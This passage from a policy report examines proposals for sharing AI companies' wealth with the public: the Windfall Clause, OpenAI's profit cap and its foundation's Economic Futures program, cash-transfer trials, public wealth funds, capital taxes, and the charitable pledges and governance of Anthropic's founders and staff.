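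A company that owed $300 billion a year would have a strong reason to look for loopholes. It might move its best AI system into a subsidiary that hadn't signed the clause. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the contract cover the parent company and all its subsidiaries and count their combined profits. If the company paid its profits out to shareholders first, it would break the law, because it must set aside what it owes before it pays dividends. Selling the AI business to another company would not help much, since the proceeds would count toward the seller's profit.

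Reinvestment is a harder problem, because a company that spends all its revenue on research and on training new models reports no profit and owes nothing, however valuable it becomes. The report aims to let signers reinvest sensibly, and leaves the accounting rules to later work. It mentions basing the obligation instead on the company's market value, which is harder to push down without angering shareholders. But then a company could owe cash in a year when it had made no profit. The report also includes the option of paying in shares instead.

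A company with a windfall might refuse to pay. It would be among the most powerful organizations in the world, and the report considers the possibility that it would bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. The report suggests choosing courts with a good record of enforcement and making the company pay the recipients' legal fees. It also raises the option of giving the recipients access to any AI system that could help the company win in court. These measures might work against a company that wanted to keep its reputation. The report acknowledges that if advanced AI weakened the rule of law, the problem would extend far beyond this contract.

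### Competition from companies that do not sign

Investors might prefer companies that keep all their profits, so signers could raise less money and lose to less public-spirited rivals. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern and say the clause may not be worth pursuing if it cannot avoid creating bad incentives.

Their best answer is to let signers pay with nonvoting shares or with bonds that convert into shares. The company could still attract new investors by selling them preferred shares, whose owners would be paid before the charity. This would reduce the disadvantage, but partly at the public's expense, because the promise is worth less the more claims the company sells that rank ahead of the charity's. The contract would need to limit those sales.

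The disadvantage would be small for most companies, since they owe nothing until their profits pass 0.1 percent of gross world product. It would matter most in a close race between companies that investors already expect to earn trillions, which is also when it matters most who wins.

### Who would spend the money

The 2020 report does not name anyone to receive the donations. It says that a distributor should use the money effectively, answer for its decisions, be seen as legitimate and be acceptable to the companies that sign. The appendix sketches three possibilities:

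- **A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund**, in which experts in fields such as public health and economics make grants to the most cost-effective projects. Managers could not approve grants that mainly benefited their own countries.
- **A Windfall Trust**, with every living person, or perhaps every adult, as an equal beneficiary. It could pay money out or invest it for future beneficiaries.
- **An AI for Good Fund**, whose teams would use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals. Governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives could share seats on the board that oversees them.

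If the Windfall Trust divided the $310.8 billion from the earlier example equally among about 8.2 billion people, each would get $38 a year. That would hardly help an American who had lost a job to AI, though it would mean more to someone living on two dollars a day. The expert fund could do far more good by spending the same money on malaria prevention, since research by GiveWell ranks some health programs above cash grants. But people who received nothing from the fund would have little reason to think its experts represented them.

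Of several proposals for holding distributors to their purpose, the most unusual is the "contract plaintiff", an outside party with a right, written into the fund's charter, to sue managers who misuse the money. In the United States, usually only state attorneys general can bring such cases, and they have many other duties. The idea seems to deserve more attention after OpenAI's restructuring, in which the public had to rely on two attorneys general.

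*Democratising AI* (2023) argues that sharing profits would also compensate the people whose writing, art and other work went into training AI models. Each person's contribution would be hard to measure. If the contributors are, in effect, most people who have ever published anything, the argument again supports something like the Windfall Trust, but if only identifiable authors and artists count, a much smaller group would have a strong claim to a special share. The paper leaves open whether and how contributors should be compensated further as the models keep earning money.

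Neither work settles who would choose the first managers or trustees. A company would have good reason to pick ones friendly to it, and might have to pick them before anyone else was paying attention.

### Why not rely on taxes

Many people would rather see elected governments collect and spend such profits. O'Keefe and colleagues are sympathetic, and say taxes have more democratic legitimacy and may be harder to avoid. Their case for the clause is mostly practical. The clause requires a few companies to agree, while a new tax needs a political majority, and a company that had already earned trillions could spend heavily on lobbying against the tax. A national tax would also mainly benefit the country that collected it, probably a rich one.

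The clause would not prevent governments from taxing the same profits. An earlier conference paper, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), suggested releasing companies from their promise if taxes and donations together became too heavy. The 2020 report adds that an independent body could decide whether a new tax was fair and international enough to replace the clause. That body would need to be very well protected, since a company could save hundreds of billions of dollars by persuading it that an ordinary national tax was good enough.

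The practical argument, that five companies are easier to persuade than a parliament, is also somewhat weaker now. It holds only if the companies are willing, and none is known to have signed in six years.

### OpenAI's profit cap and the clause's successors

The closest a leading AI company has come to a Windfall Clause is OpenAI's former profit cap, which assigned everything above a set return on investment to its nonprofit. The 2020 report discusses the cap as a related model. The table compares the clause and the cap with the shares that replaced the cap in 2025.

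| | Profit cap, 2019–2025 | Windfall Clause | OpenAI Foundation's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the public purpose starts to benefit | Mainly after investors reach their caps | When annual profit passes 0.1% of gross world product | As soon as the shares have value |
| Share of each further dollar of profit | All of it above the caps | 1, 20 or 50 cents | 26 cents at the recapitalization, probably less now |
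| Who receives it | OpenAI's nonprofit | An outside distributor | The OpenAI Foundation |

The cap was far more generous than the clause in extreme cases, and it came with control of the company. The clause would share money but let the company keep control of decisions about advanced AI.

The cap's history also shows a weakness that the Windfall Clause might share. Two parties to a contract can usually agree to change it, and the nonprofit's board, with its close ties to the company, agreed to give up the cap. A Windfall Clause with an outside distributor would be harder to renegotiate, but only if the distributor were truly independent.

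Companies now seem to prefer giving shares. The OpenAI Foundation holds a warrant that pays out only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold by 2040. This resembles a version of the clause in the 2020 report, under which a nonprofit would receive new shares if a company's market value passed a set level. *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, October 2026) reported that Anthropic had pledged 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund.

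Even a small stake in a company can be worth more than the clause. Leaving taxes aside, a 5 percent owner's share of the profit is larger than what the clause would collect until the company earns about $1.5 trillion a year. For a 20 percent owner, that threshold is nearly $13 trillion a year. Shares also keep their value when a company reinvests everything it earns, as a fast-growing AI company may do for many years.

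## The Economic Futures program and proposals for sharing AI's income

In May 2026 the OpenAI Foundation pledged an initial $250 million to Economic Futures, its program to prepare for large economic changes from AI and help people share in the gains. The foundation does not appear to have named any recipients yet. The policies it wants to study would cost far more than any foundation has, so governments would have to pay for them.

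### What the foundation pledged

Siddarth and Zaremba divide the program into three parts in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*. Divya Siddarth co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works to give the public a say in AI.

The first part is for gathering better information. Many studies of AI and jobs estimate which tasks a machine could do, but that isn't enough to predict how many people will lose work. If AI can do six of a bookkeeper's ten tasks, an accounting firm might dismiss half its bookkeepers, or keep them all and sell more advice. The foundation wants to fund a global counterpart to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which measures employment and pay, and a modern version of O*NET, a US database of the tasks that make up each job. It also wants statistics on what people can do and obtain, as well as what they earn. For example, someone who gets good legal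 advice from a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $500 is better off, but measured economic output falls.

The second part would help workers through the disruption. One option is wage loss insurance, which pays people who lose a job and have to take a lower-paid one. If a worker's pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 and the insurance covered half the gap, the worker would get $10,000 a year until the coverage ended. Siddarth and Zaremba are lukewarm about traditional retraining, for which the evidence is mixed. They also want to fund governments' ability to run such programs, since generous unemployment insurance does little good if the unemployment office cannot process claims.

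The third part is for a future in which these measures are not enough, because wage loss insurance works only if workers can find another job. Here the foundation would turn ideas such as public wealth funds and new taxes into designs detailed enough to test.

### The program since May

The foundation said it expected to announce its first initiatives later in 2026. Since then the program seems to have become somewhat less prominent. In the spring, the OpenAI Foundation still listed "jobs and economic impact" among the areas that would share its $1 billion commitment. In a recruitment post of August 20, it described the same commitment but gave AI resilience, life sciences and civil society as the examples. On October 1, its home page listed those three as its "initial priority programs", and none of the six recent posts there was about Economic Futures.

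This suggests that the foundation may have dropped the program, but it is far from proof. A week before the recruitment post, Makanju wrote that the foundation was examining how AI would shape jobs and the economy. The foundation had also approved $1 billion in grants by early December, while the grants it announced from spring onward total roughly $600 million to $700 million. Some of the difference could be for Economic Futures, or it could all be for something else.

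When it made the pledge, the foundation also invited people to describe how AI was affecting their work and communities, hoping to learn things that formal research might miss. So far, it has not published a summary of the replies or named a decision they influenced, whereas the OpenAI Nonprofit Commission at least ended its consultation with a public report.

### OpenAI's own policy grants

OpenAI, the company, has moved faster with much less money. In April 2026 it published a policy paper with ideas for sharing AI's gains and invited others to develop or challenge them. More than 400 people and organizations responded, according to OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). In August the company chose 14 projects, which will share $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 each, and up to $1 million in credits for using its models.

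Chalfant (2026) reported in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* that the recipients include conservative and liberal organizations. Six of the projects are about jobs, benefits, taxes or ownership, judging by the descriptions in OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The Progressive Policy Institute will design "livelihood insurance", which would pay out when a whole occupation declines. A translator, for example, would not have to prove that they lost their job because of AI rather than a bad manager or a recession. The American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute will write scenarios for low, moderate and high disruption, and list the signs that should prompt a government to act on each.

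These projects last six months, and their results are due in 2027. The grants can fund a paper or a prototype, but a trial that sends people money for several years costs hundreds of times as much.

### Cash payments and the OpenResearch study

The simplest way to share income is to send people money without conditions. Taxpayers or a public fund would pay everyone in a country or everyone below a certain income. Altman began a research project on the idea in 2016, while running the startup investor Y Combinator. The project became OpenResearch, a nonprofit, and he later helped pay for its trial of cash payments, one of the largest ever held in the United States.

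OpenResearch recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. Their household incomes were no more than three times the federal poverty line and averaged about $30,000 a year. OpenResearch randomly chose 1,000 of them to receive $1,000 a month for three years, starting in late 2020. The other 2,000 were the control group and received $50 a month, which gave them a reason to keep answering surveys. Because the selection was random, the researchers could attribute later differences between the groups to the money.

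*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than the control group, or about eight working days a year. They spent most of that time on leisure. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. The share of recipients who were working or looking for work was 2 percentage points lower than in the control group. Excluding the payments, recipients' income was about $1,500 a year lower. The researchers found no improvement in job quality, though they had hoped recipients would use the money to find better jobs.

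Recipients' households spent at least $300 a month more than control households, according to *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024). The biggest increases were in spending on housing, food and cars.

**Health.** Recipients felt less stress and had more secure access to food in the first year, but these gains faded. They used hospitals and emergency rooms more and spent about $20 a month more on medical care. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found no improvement in physical health from either surveys or blood tests, and could rule out even small improvements. Three years may be too short for money to affect rates of heart disease or diabetes among people in their twenties and thirties.

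The results offer some support to both supporters and opponents of a basic income. Recipients did work less, but their own income fell by only about an eighth of the payment, and income statistics don't capture what someone gains by choosing to spend an extra hour with their children. But the payment changed people's lives less than many advocates had hoped.

### A trial in an economy full of jobs

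The study provides little evidence about a world in which AI does most paid work. Nearly all the recipients could have found jobs, so it measured how many chose to work a little less. It did not test the more worrying case, how people would live and what they would do all day if nobody wanted to hire them. The $1,000 a month came on top of participants' wages, and as someone's only income it would fall below the US poverty line.

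The participants also knew that the payments would stop after three years, which made it risky to quit a job or turn down a promotion. A permanent income might reduce work more. The 1,000 recipients were scattered over two states and were too few to affect rents, wages or prices. If every tenant in a city received $1,000 a month, landlords might take some of it by raising rents. Donors funded the trial, so it did not test the effect of the taxes that a national program would need.

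Other evidence fills some of these gaps. Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend since 1982, and Jones and Marinescu (2018), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, found no fall in overall employment, although more people worked part time. They attribute this to residents spending the dividend locally, which creates jobs and offsets any decision to work less. But the dividend is only one or two thousand dollars in most years. In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly is paying every adult in 44 villages about $22 a month for 12 years, which shows what happens when a whole community receives money for a long time. However, results from rural Kenya are a poor guide to how such payments would affect an American city after mass automation.

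Siddarth and Zaremba hope AI can help by simulating an economy with many software agents that act as workers, companies and households. One of OpenAI's August grants supports such work at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The researchers will build simulated households from anonymized financial records, use them to predict how people would respond to a government payment, and compare the predictions with what people did after earlier payments. This is a sensible check for ordinary policies, but nobody can run it for an economy with little paid work, because there are no records of one.

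### Public wealth funds

A public wealth fund owns investments on behalf of a country or state and spends some of the earnings. Norway's and Alaska's funds, the two models that Siddarth and Zaremba mention, both started with oil money but share it differently.

Norway's fund pays into the national budget, so Norwegians benefit through hospitals, schools and pensions. It holds $2.1 trillion and now provides more of the budget than oil profits do, according to The Fulcrum. Alaska pays residents directly, including children, and each received $1,312 in 2023 (Fortune, 2024). Norway's method lets a government spend more on those who need it most, but Alaska's is easier to defend politically because voters notice when their check shrinks.

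For AI, the equivalent of oil would be shares in AI companies. OpenAI's April paper proposed a fund that AI companies would help start. It would make long-term investments and pay the returns to Americans as dividends, according to Quartz's *OpenAI’s policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers*. The fund is meant to include people who own no shares. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues for it because, if machines produce more of the wealth and workers less, most of the money will go to whoever owns the machines.

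Under Altman's version, which is quite small, each leading US developer would give 5 percent of its shares to a fund like Alaska's. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of the Financial Times' reporting. The talks were at an early stage, and the deal might need an act of Congress. According to Fortune (2026), Altman first suggested the idea to President Trump in early 2025, and the discussions have been about companies giving shares voluntarily.

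A bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026 would take ten times that share, requiring AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales to give up half their stock. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would represent the public's interest in the companies. Sanders expects the resulting sovereign wealth fund to hold $7 trillion and pay every American $1,000 a year (Munis, *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*, 2026). Some of the money would go to housing and other public needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026).

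The two also differ over how much power the government would have over the companies. Sanders wants it to be able to block company decisions that would harm Americans, which half the stock could allow but five percent would not. Altman met Sanders in June and agreed that the public should own part of the AI companies, but said he could not support 50 percent.

Munis thought the Sanders bill was unlikely to become law, and it had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it. But in a July survey, 69 percent of Americans supported making AI companies give half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). Support might fall once opponents point out that many people's pension savings include shares in the same companies.

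### What a fund would pay

The arithmetic is simple:

yearly payment per adult = size of fund × payout rate ÷ number of adults

A $1 trillion fund that earns 4 percent a year after inflation could pay out $40 billion a year without shrinking in real terms. If the money were divided equally among the roughly 270 million adults in the United States, each would receive about $148 a year. The table applies the same rate to other amounts.

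| Fund | Size | Paid out each year | Per US adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of OpenAI, at its March 2026 valuation | $42.6 billion | $1.7 billion | $6 |
| Example fund | $1 trillion | $40 billion | $148 |
| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion | $280 billion | $1,037 |
| Fund able to match the OpenResearch payments | $81 trillion | $3.24 trillion | $12,000 |

The last fund would be worth about two-thirds of the world's annual output. Norway can do so much with its fund mainly because it has so few people, which leaves roughly $375,000 in the fund for each Norwegian.

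Sanders arrives at $1,000 for every American, including children, by assuming that the companies will pay dividends of 5 percent of their value. This is optimistic, because large American companies usually pay less than 2 percent, and some of the most valuable AI companies, including OpenAI, were not profitable when he introduced the bill. At 1.5 percent, each American would get about $300. The fund could sell shares to pay more, but later payments would fall if it sold them faster than they gained value.

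All these sums would grow if AI companies became much more valuable, which is the situation the proposals are designed for. If OpenAI's value rose twentyfold from its March level, its 5 percent would pay each adult about $126 a year, which still wouldn't replace a salary.

### Whether the public should own AI shares

Salvaggio (2026) objects in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* that such a fund would tie social programs to the AI industry's success. A crash in AI shares would cut the payments, perhaps during a recession. Voters who depended on the payments might also oppose safety rules that lowered the companies' profits. A government that owned half of an AI company would lose money by regulating it strictly, and the OpenAI Foundation has the same conflict of interest on a smaller scale.

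A good reply to the first half of this objection is that a fund holding AI shares would work somewhat like insurance. Workers would need the payments most if AI took their jobs, and in that case AI companies would probably be very profitable. If AI disappointed investors, the fund would shrink, but people would still have their wages.

The insurance fails if AI replaces workers without making AI companies rich. Competition could drive down the price of AI until most of the gain went to customers, or to companies in other industries that had cut their payrolls. Siddarth and Zaremba treat this as a central unknown, and say the value might end up in wages, profit margins, lower prices, the tax base or owners' rents. A fund with shares in the whole economy would be safer than one with shares only in AI companies. Norway spreads its investments for a similar reason.

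Public ownership also does not determine who benefits. The US government already owns 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, which it bought with unused grant money from a Biden-era law, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. The income from the government's shareholdings has no set purpose, and an analysis in Fortune (2026) found no rule directing it to people harmed by AI. The Trump administration has not decided what it would do with AI shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wants to put them toward Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children and would give nothing to adults who lose their jobs.

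### Moving taxes from labor to capital

Governments could also tax AI's income and spend the revenue on cash payments or services. They may need to change their tax systems anyway, because most governments rely heavily on taxing wages. In the US, individual income and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue, while the corporate income tax brings in about a tenth.

Suppose a government taxes wages at 30 percent and profits at 20 percent, and a company replaces a worker who earned $80,000 with software that costs $30,000 a year. The government loses $24,000 in tax on the wages. It gains $10,000 from the company's extra $50,000 of profit, and at most $6,000 from the software's maker. Its revenue therefore falls by at least a third, while the worker now needs support. Revenue falls further if the maker is losing money, as many AI companies are, or is in another country.

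Siddarth and Zaremba want to study a shift toward taxing capital and economic rents. A rent is income beyond what an owner needs to keep supplying something, such as the extra price of land in a city center or the profit of a monopoly. In theory a government can tax rents without reducing production, since land, for example, will still be there. But it is hard to tell how much of the profit from AI is monopoly rent and how much is the reward for a risky investment that succeeded. A tax on both would discourage some investment.

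In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman proposed that every company above a certain size pay 2.5 percent of its market value each year in shares, and that landowners pay 2.5 percent of the value of their land in cash. A national fund would distribute both equally to all adults. He estimated that each adult would receive about $13,500 a year after a decade of growth.

That plan was much more generous than the one Altman has discussed with the Trump administration, under which AI developers would give about 5 percent of their companies. The earlier plan would have taken about that much in two years and 22 percent in ten. It also covered every large company, so it did not depend on guessing which industry would profit from AI. OpenAI's April paper does support higher taxes on capital gains, according to Salvaggio.

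Since nobody knows how fast AI will change the economy, Siddarth and Zaremba suggest taxes that adjust automatically. A law might raise the tax on capital by one percentage point whenever labor's share of national income fell by two. Governments would avoid acting too early, and companies would have less reason to fight the law while its effects were still hypothetical. This approach would work only with trustworthy statistics, which gives the first part of the foundation's program a practical use. The Tax Foundation, a research group, will use its OpenAI grant to study how AI could change government revenue and to compare different taxes.

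### Shares of computing power

Altman suggested in 2024 that people might receive computing power instead of money. Each person would own a share of the capacity that runs an advanced AI model and could use it, sell it or donate it, for example to cancer researchers. AI companies would have to set the capacity aside, or governments would have to buy it for their citizens. Siddarth and Zaremba list access to computing power as one possible way to share economic growth. The European Centre for International Political Economy has an OpenAI grant to develop a framework for a "Right to AI".

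If people can freely sell their slices of computing capacity, receiving a slice is close to receiving a cash payment whose value depends on the price of computing. The price per unit has fallen quickly for decades, so a fixed amount of computing could soon be worth little. A fixed share of all capacity would hold its value better and grow as companies built more data centers.

If people can't sell their slices, the plan is worse than cash for most of them. A laid-off driver, for example, couldn't use the allowance to pay rent. It would be most useful to people who already had a good idea, an education and a fast internet connection. It would also bring AI companies many new users, and could cost them less than an equal cash payment if they had spare capacity. The best argument for the plan is that in an economy run by AI, access to AI might become so important that nobody should have to depend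 on a company's willingness to sell it.

### What a foundation can do

The foundation's $250 million amounts to 93 cents per American adult. If the foundation could sell everything it reported owning at the end of 2025 for the full $167 billion, it could pay every adult $1,000 a month for about 19 days. Lasting redistribution needs annual revenue and the power to compel payment, and governments have both. Voluntary contracts such as the Windfall Clause could in principle provide the revenue if companies signed them.

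But $250 million is a lot for research, enough to pay about 7,000 people $1,000 a month for three years, seven times as many as in the OpenResearch study. It might be better to pay everyone in a few towns, so that researchers could see the effects on rents, wages and local businesses. The foundation could also test wage loss insurance in places where a large employer has just cut jobs because of AI. That would be closer to the conditions that matter than another trial among people who can easily find work.

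Funding data collection may be even better value for money. Without good data, a government could take a year to recognize mass job losses, and would spend that year arguing about whether they were happening. However, a statistical series is useful only if it continues for decades, and the foundation appeared to change its emphasis within a few months of its pledge, so a national agency should eventually take over. The work also needs protection from the funder's interests, because data showing that ChatGPT was destroying jobs could lead to taxes on the company that supplies the foundation's wealth.

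A foundation can also influence which policies governments take seriously, so OpenAI's position deserves some suspicion. The company has proposed a public wealth fund, its chief executive has ruled out a 50 percent stake, and its foundation plans to pay for research on how such funds should work. Researchers who hope for part of the $250 million may find it easier to recommend a 5 percent stake than a 50 percent one. The foundation could reduce this pressure by letting independent reviewers choose the projects and funding research on some of its critics' proposals, including the Sanders plan.

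### People outside the United States

Siddarth and Zaremba want to share the gains with "people around the world", but the main American proposals do not. Sanders would pay Americans, and Altman's fund would belong to the US government, although OpenAI says a billion people around the world use ChatGPT. Many of them helped train AI models with their writing, and some will lose jobs to AI. Sanders expects $350 billion a year, which would give each American about $1,000. If that money were split equally among everyone on Earth, each person would get about $43, and American voters would probably oppose that.

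Other countries could tax AI companies on what they sell locally. France and the United Kingdom already tax some revenue of large digital companies this way, and the United States has responded with threats of tariffs. AI companies might also withdraw their services from a small country that imposed such a tax on its own. Countries acting together would have more bargaining power.

A rich country without AI companies can buy shares in foreign ones. Norway's sovereign wealth fund has large holdings in American technology companies, so Norwegians will benefit if AI makes those companies more valuable. Malawi has no comparable savings to invest. A treaty could give poorer countries part of the tax revenue from AI companies, or shares in them, but a country has less reason to sign the more it would have to give.

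OpenAI's August grants fund some work on this problem. The Windfall Trust, which shares its name with one of the recipients imagined in the 2020 Windfall Clause report, will run working groups in the United States, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Latin America, plus one on international coordination. None of the five regional groups covers Africa or Asia, where most people live.

The OpenAI Foundation is free of some of these constraints, since it does not answer to American voters and can make grants abroad. With a 5 percent payout of $8.35 billion a year, it could give more than 30 million very poor people $22 a month, the amount GiveDirectly gives in Kenya. The foundation could also put some of its OpenAI shares into a fund for low-income countries, which would give their people a claim on AI's profits that does not depend on a foreign government's generosity.

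## Giving by Anthropic's founders and staff

The seven founders and several thousand employees of Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, hold most of the charitable money that the company's success has created, and they choose for themselves what to give and to whom. No foundation controls the company.

The sums became easier to estimate in November 2026, when Anthropic listed on the stock market. It sold shares at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The table uses the price of $87.64 on November 23, after three days of trading. The staff figures are adapted from an estimate by TechCrunch.

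| Source of money | Value on November 23 | Who decides where it goes | When it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $118 billion | Each founder | Some from spring 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic's board, for now | No timetable |
| Staff pledges, with Anthropic's match | $70 billion | Mostly employees | Mainly from spring 2027 |

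These commitments cover about 3 billion shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes their total value by about $3 billion. The shares first traded at $111.50 and fell to $87.64 in three days, which reduced possible giving by about $72 billion.

### What the founders promised

At least two of the founders took an early interest in philanthropy. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, recounts that Jared Kaplan, now the chief science officer, and Dario Amodei, now the chief executive, shared a car to an event as doctoral students and spent the ride discussing which charities do the most good. Anthropic says all seven founders made their pledge when they started the company.

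*Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Anthropic's registration statement for the listing, in which the founders pledge 80 percent of "their personal equity in Anthropic". News reports often describe this as 80 percent of their wealth, but the pledge leaves out anything else they own. The filing also describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They have no legal force, and the founders have not settled the timing or the recipients.

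Similar promises have a mixed record. People who sign the Giving Pledge, which Warren Buffett and Bill and Melinda Gates started in 2010, promise to give away at least half of their wealth. Of the 22 American signers who had died by 2025, only eight had given away that much, even counting gifts in their wills. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

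There are some reasons to expect better from Anthropic's founders. They have made the promise repeatedly and in public, and in January 2026 Amodei criticized rich people who dismiss philanthropy as fraudulent or useless, calling that attitude "cynical and nihilistic" (NDTV, *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*).

The founders would still be very rich if they kept the promise. Each has about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). At the listing price, a founder who gave away 80 percent would still have about $4 billion. In January, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate that each founder's entire fortune was $3.7 billion.

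### How Anthropic matches staff gifts

Anthropic matches the shares that employees pledge to charity, and about half the staff take part. In 2022, according to its job page, it offered three shares for each one pledged, on up to half of an employee's equity grant. Employees hired since the start of 2025 get a one-for-one match, reportedly on up to a quarter of their grant. Those hired earlier have kept the three-for-one rate.

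Suppose Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion and an employee owns 0.01 percent of it, all from equity grants. The employee pledges as much as Anthropic will match.

| | Early terms | Terms from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's stake | $150 million | $150 million |
| Employee pledges | $75 million | $37.5 million |
| Anthropic adds | $225 million | $37.5 million |
| Total for charity | $300 million | $75 million |

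Under the early terms, charity gets twice as much as the employee owned. TechCrunch's estimate suggests that these terms still account for most of the money. At $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion, which would be matched with about $53 billion. This implies that roughly two-thirds of the pledged shares qualify for the early three-to-one match.

Other shareholders bear the cost, because each new share the company gives away reduces their percentage of the business. The match cost $541 million in 2025, about 4 percent of operating expenses, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). Weinberg notes in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that this kind of expense uses no cash.

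The match has worked much as O'Keefe and colleagues hoped the Windfall Clause would. Anthropic promised the shares when they were worth little, and could hardly have offered such generous terms after the company's value reached a trillion dollars. Unlike the clause, the match lets the company's staff choose the charities.

### From a share to a grant

An employee's shares usually have to pass through several stages before a charity can spend the money.

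1. **Waiting.** Staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first trading day, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. Many cannot sell or give away most of the rest until spring 2027.
2. **Giving.** The employee can transfer shares to a donor-advised fund, such as one at Daffy, which works with Anthropic. Besides the usual deduction, the employee can generally avoid tax on the shares' rise in value.
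3. **Selling.** The fund's sponsor sells the shares. Anthropic's matching shares carry no vote, but they generally become ordinary voting shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them.
4. **Granting.** The employee recommends charities, with no legal deadline for doing so.

If the employee in the example has pledged under the early terms and the share price falls by 30 percent before the sponsor sells, the account then holds $210 million. Charities receive $21 million in the first year if the employee recommends grants of 10 percent a year, or nothing if the employee is still deciding where to give.

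Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, told Pollard that people working in AI are already giving and that this generation will move faster than earlier ones. Nash's business depends on such donors, but his prediction is plausible. Many of them think the next few years will be decisive for AI, so they have little reason to wait.

### A fund that the company still owns

The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company announced in October 2026, received 5 percent of Anthropic's shares. The company's board may add up to another 2 percent each time the share price rises 50 percent above the previous milestone, starting from $83, so the first milestone is $124.50. To reach a milestone, the price has to close above it on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days.

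If the price rose tenfold, the fund would have passed five milestones and could own up to about 15 percent of the company, though Anthropic's board can choose to add no shares. The OpenAI Foundation's warrant starts to pay only above a tenfold rise.

The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns and controls, whereas at OpenAI the foundation controls the business. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), this form lets the fund switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to charities and direct payments to groups like workers who have lost their jobs to AI. Anthropic says the fund will not use any of its shares to pay for lobbying or political gifts.

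The fund has no minimum payout and does not file a public tax return like the one that revealed the OpenAI Foundation's wealth. Anthropic's board decides what the fund gives until the board approves a governance structure. For now, the $74 billion is best seen as a pledge, because the shares have only moved from the company to its own subsidiary.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust makes no grants. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the trust's special shares let it elect and remove a majority of the board but give it no claim on the company's money.

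Anthropic's trust loses no money when the share price falls, so its members can put safety first without making any charity poorer. The trust therefore avoids one of the OpenAI Foundation's worst conflicts of interest, that delaying a model can shrink the foundation's grant budget.

In October 2026 Anthropic named Chris Stubbs to the trust. Stubbs is a Harvard astrophysicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, the other members are:

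- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve

One seat was still empty after Stubbs joined. The former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left it in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Trustees are supposed to be independent of management, but their independence is harder to believe in if the company may later hire them.

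The trust's power is also limited. The founders jointly own a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of its four members is known mainly for work on AI safety, which supports his view, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee now includes Christiano.

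Amodei warned in January that wealth could become concentrated enough to "break society", as Sataua reports. The pledge could greatly reduce the founders' fortunes, but giving away shares would barely weaken their control of Anthropic. A founder keeps a say over the special share as long as they hold 2 percent of the ordinary shares they had at the listing, so they could donate the other 98 percent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that two charities with Anthropic shares have irrevocably given Amodei their votes.

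### What Anthropic itself pays for

Anthropic already funds some outside work separately from the Public Benefit Fund. Its main commitments are $200 million to study and address AI's effects on workers, $150 million for a fellowship called Claude Corps, and $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. These total $400 million, about 0.5% of the value of the shares in the fund.

The labor commitment is slightly smaller than what the OpenAI Foundation pledged for its Economic Futures program. Anthropic acknowledges that the speed of AI progress may call for bolder measures, which it lists as a possible use of the Public Benefit Fund.

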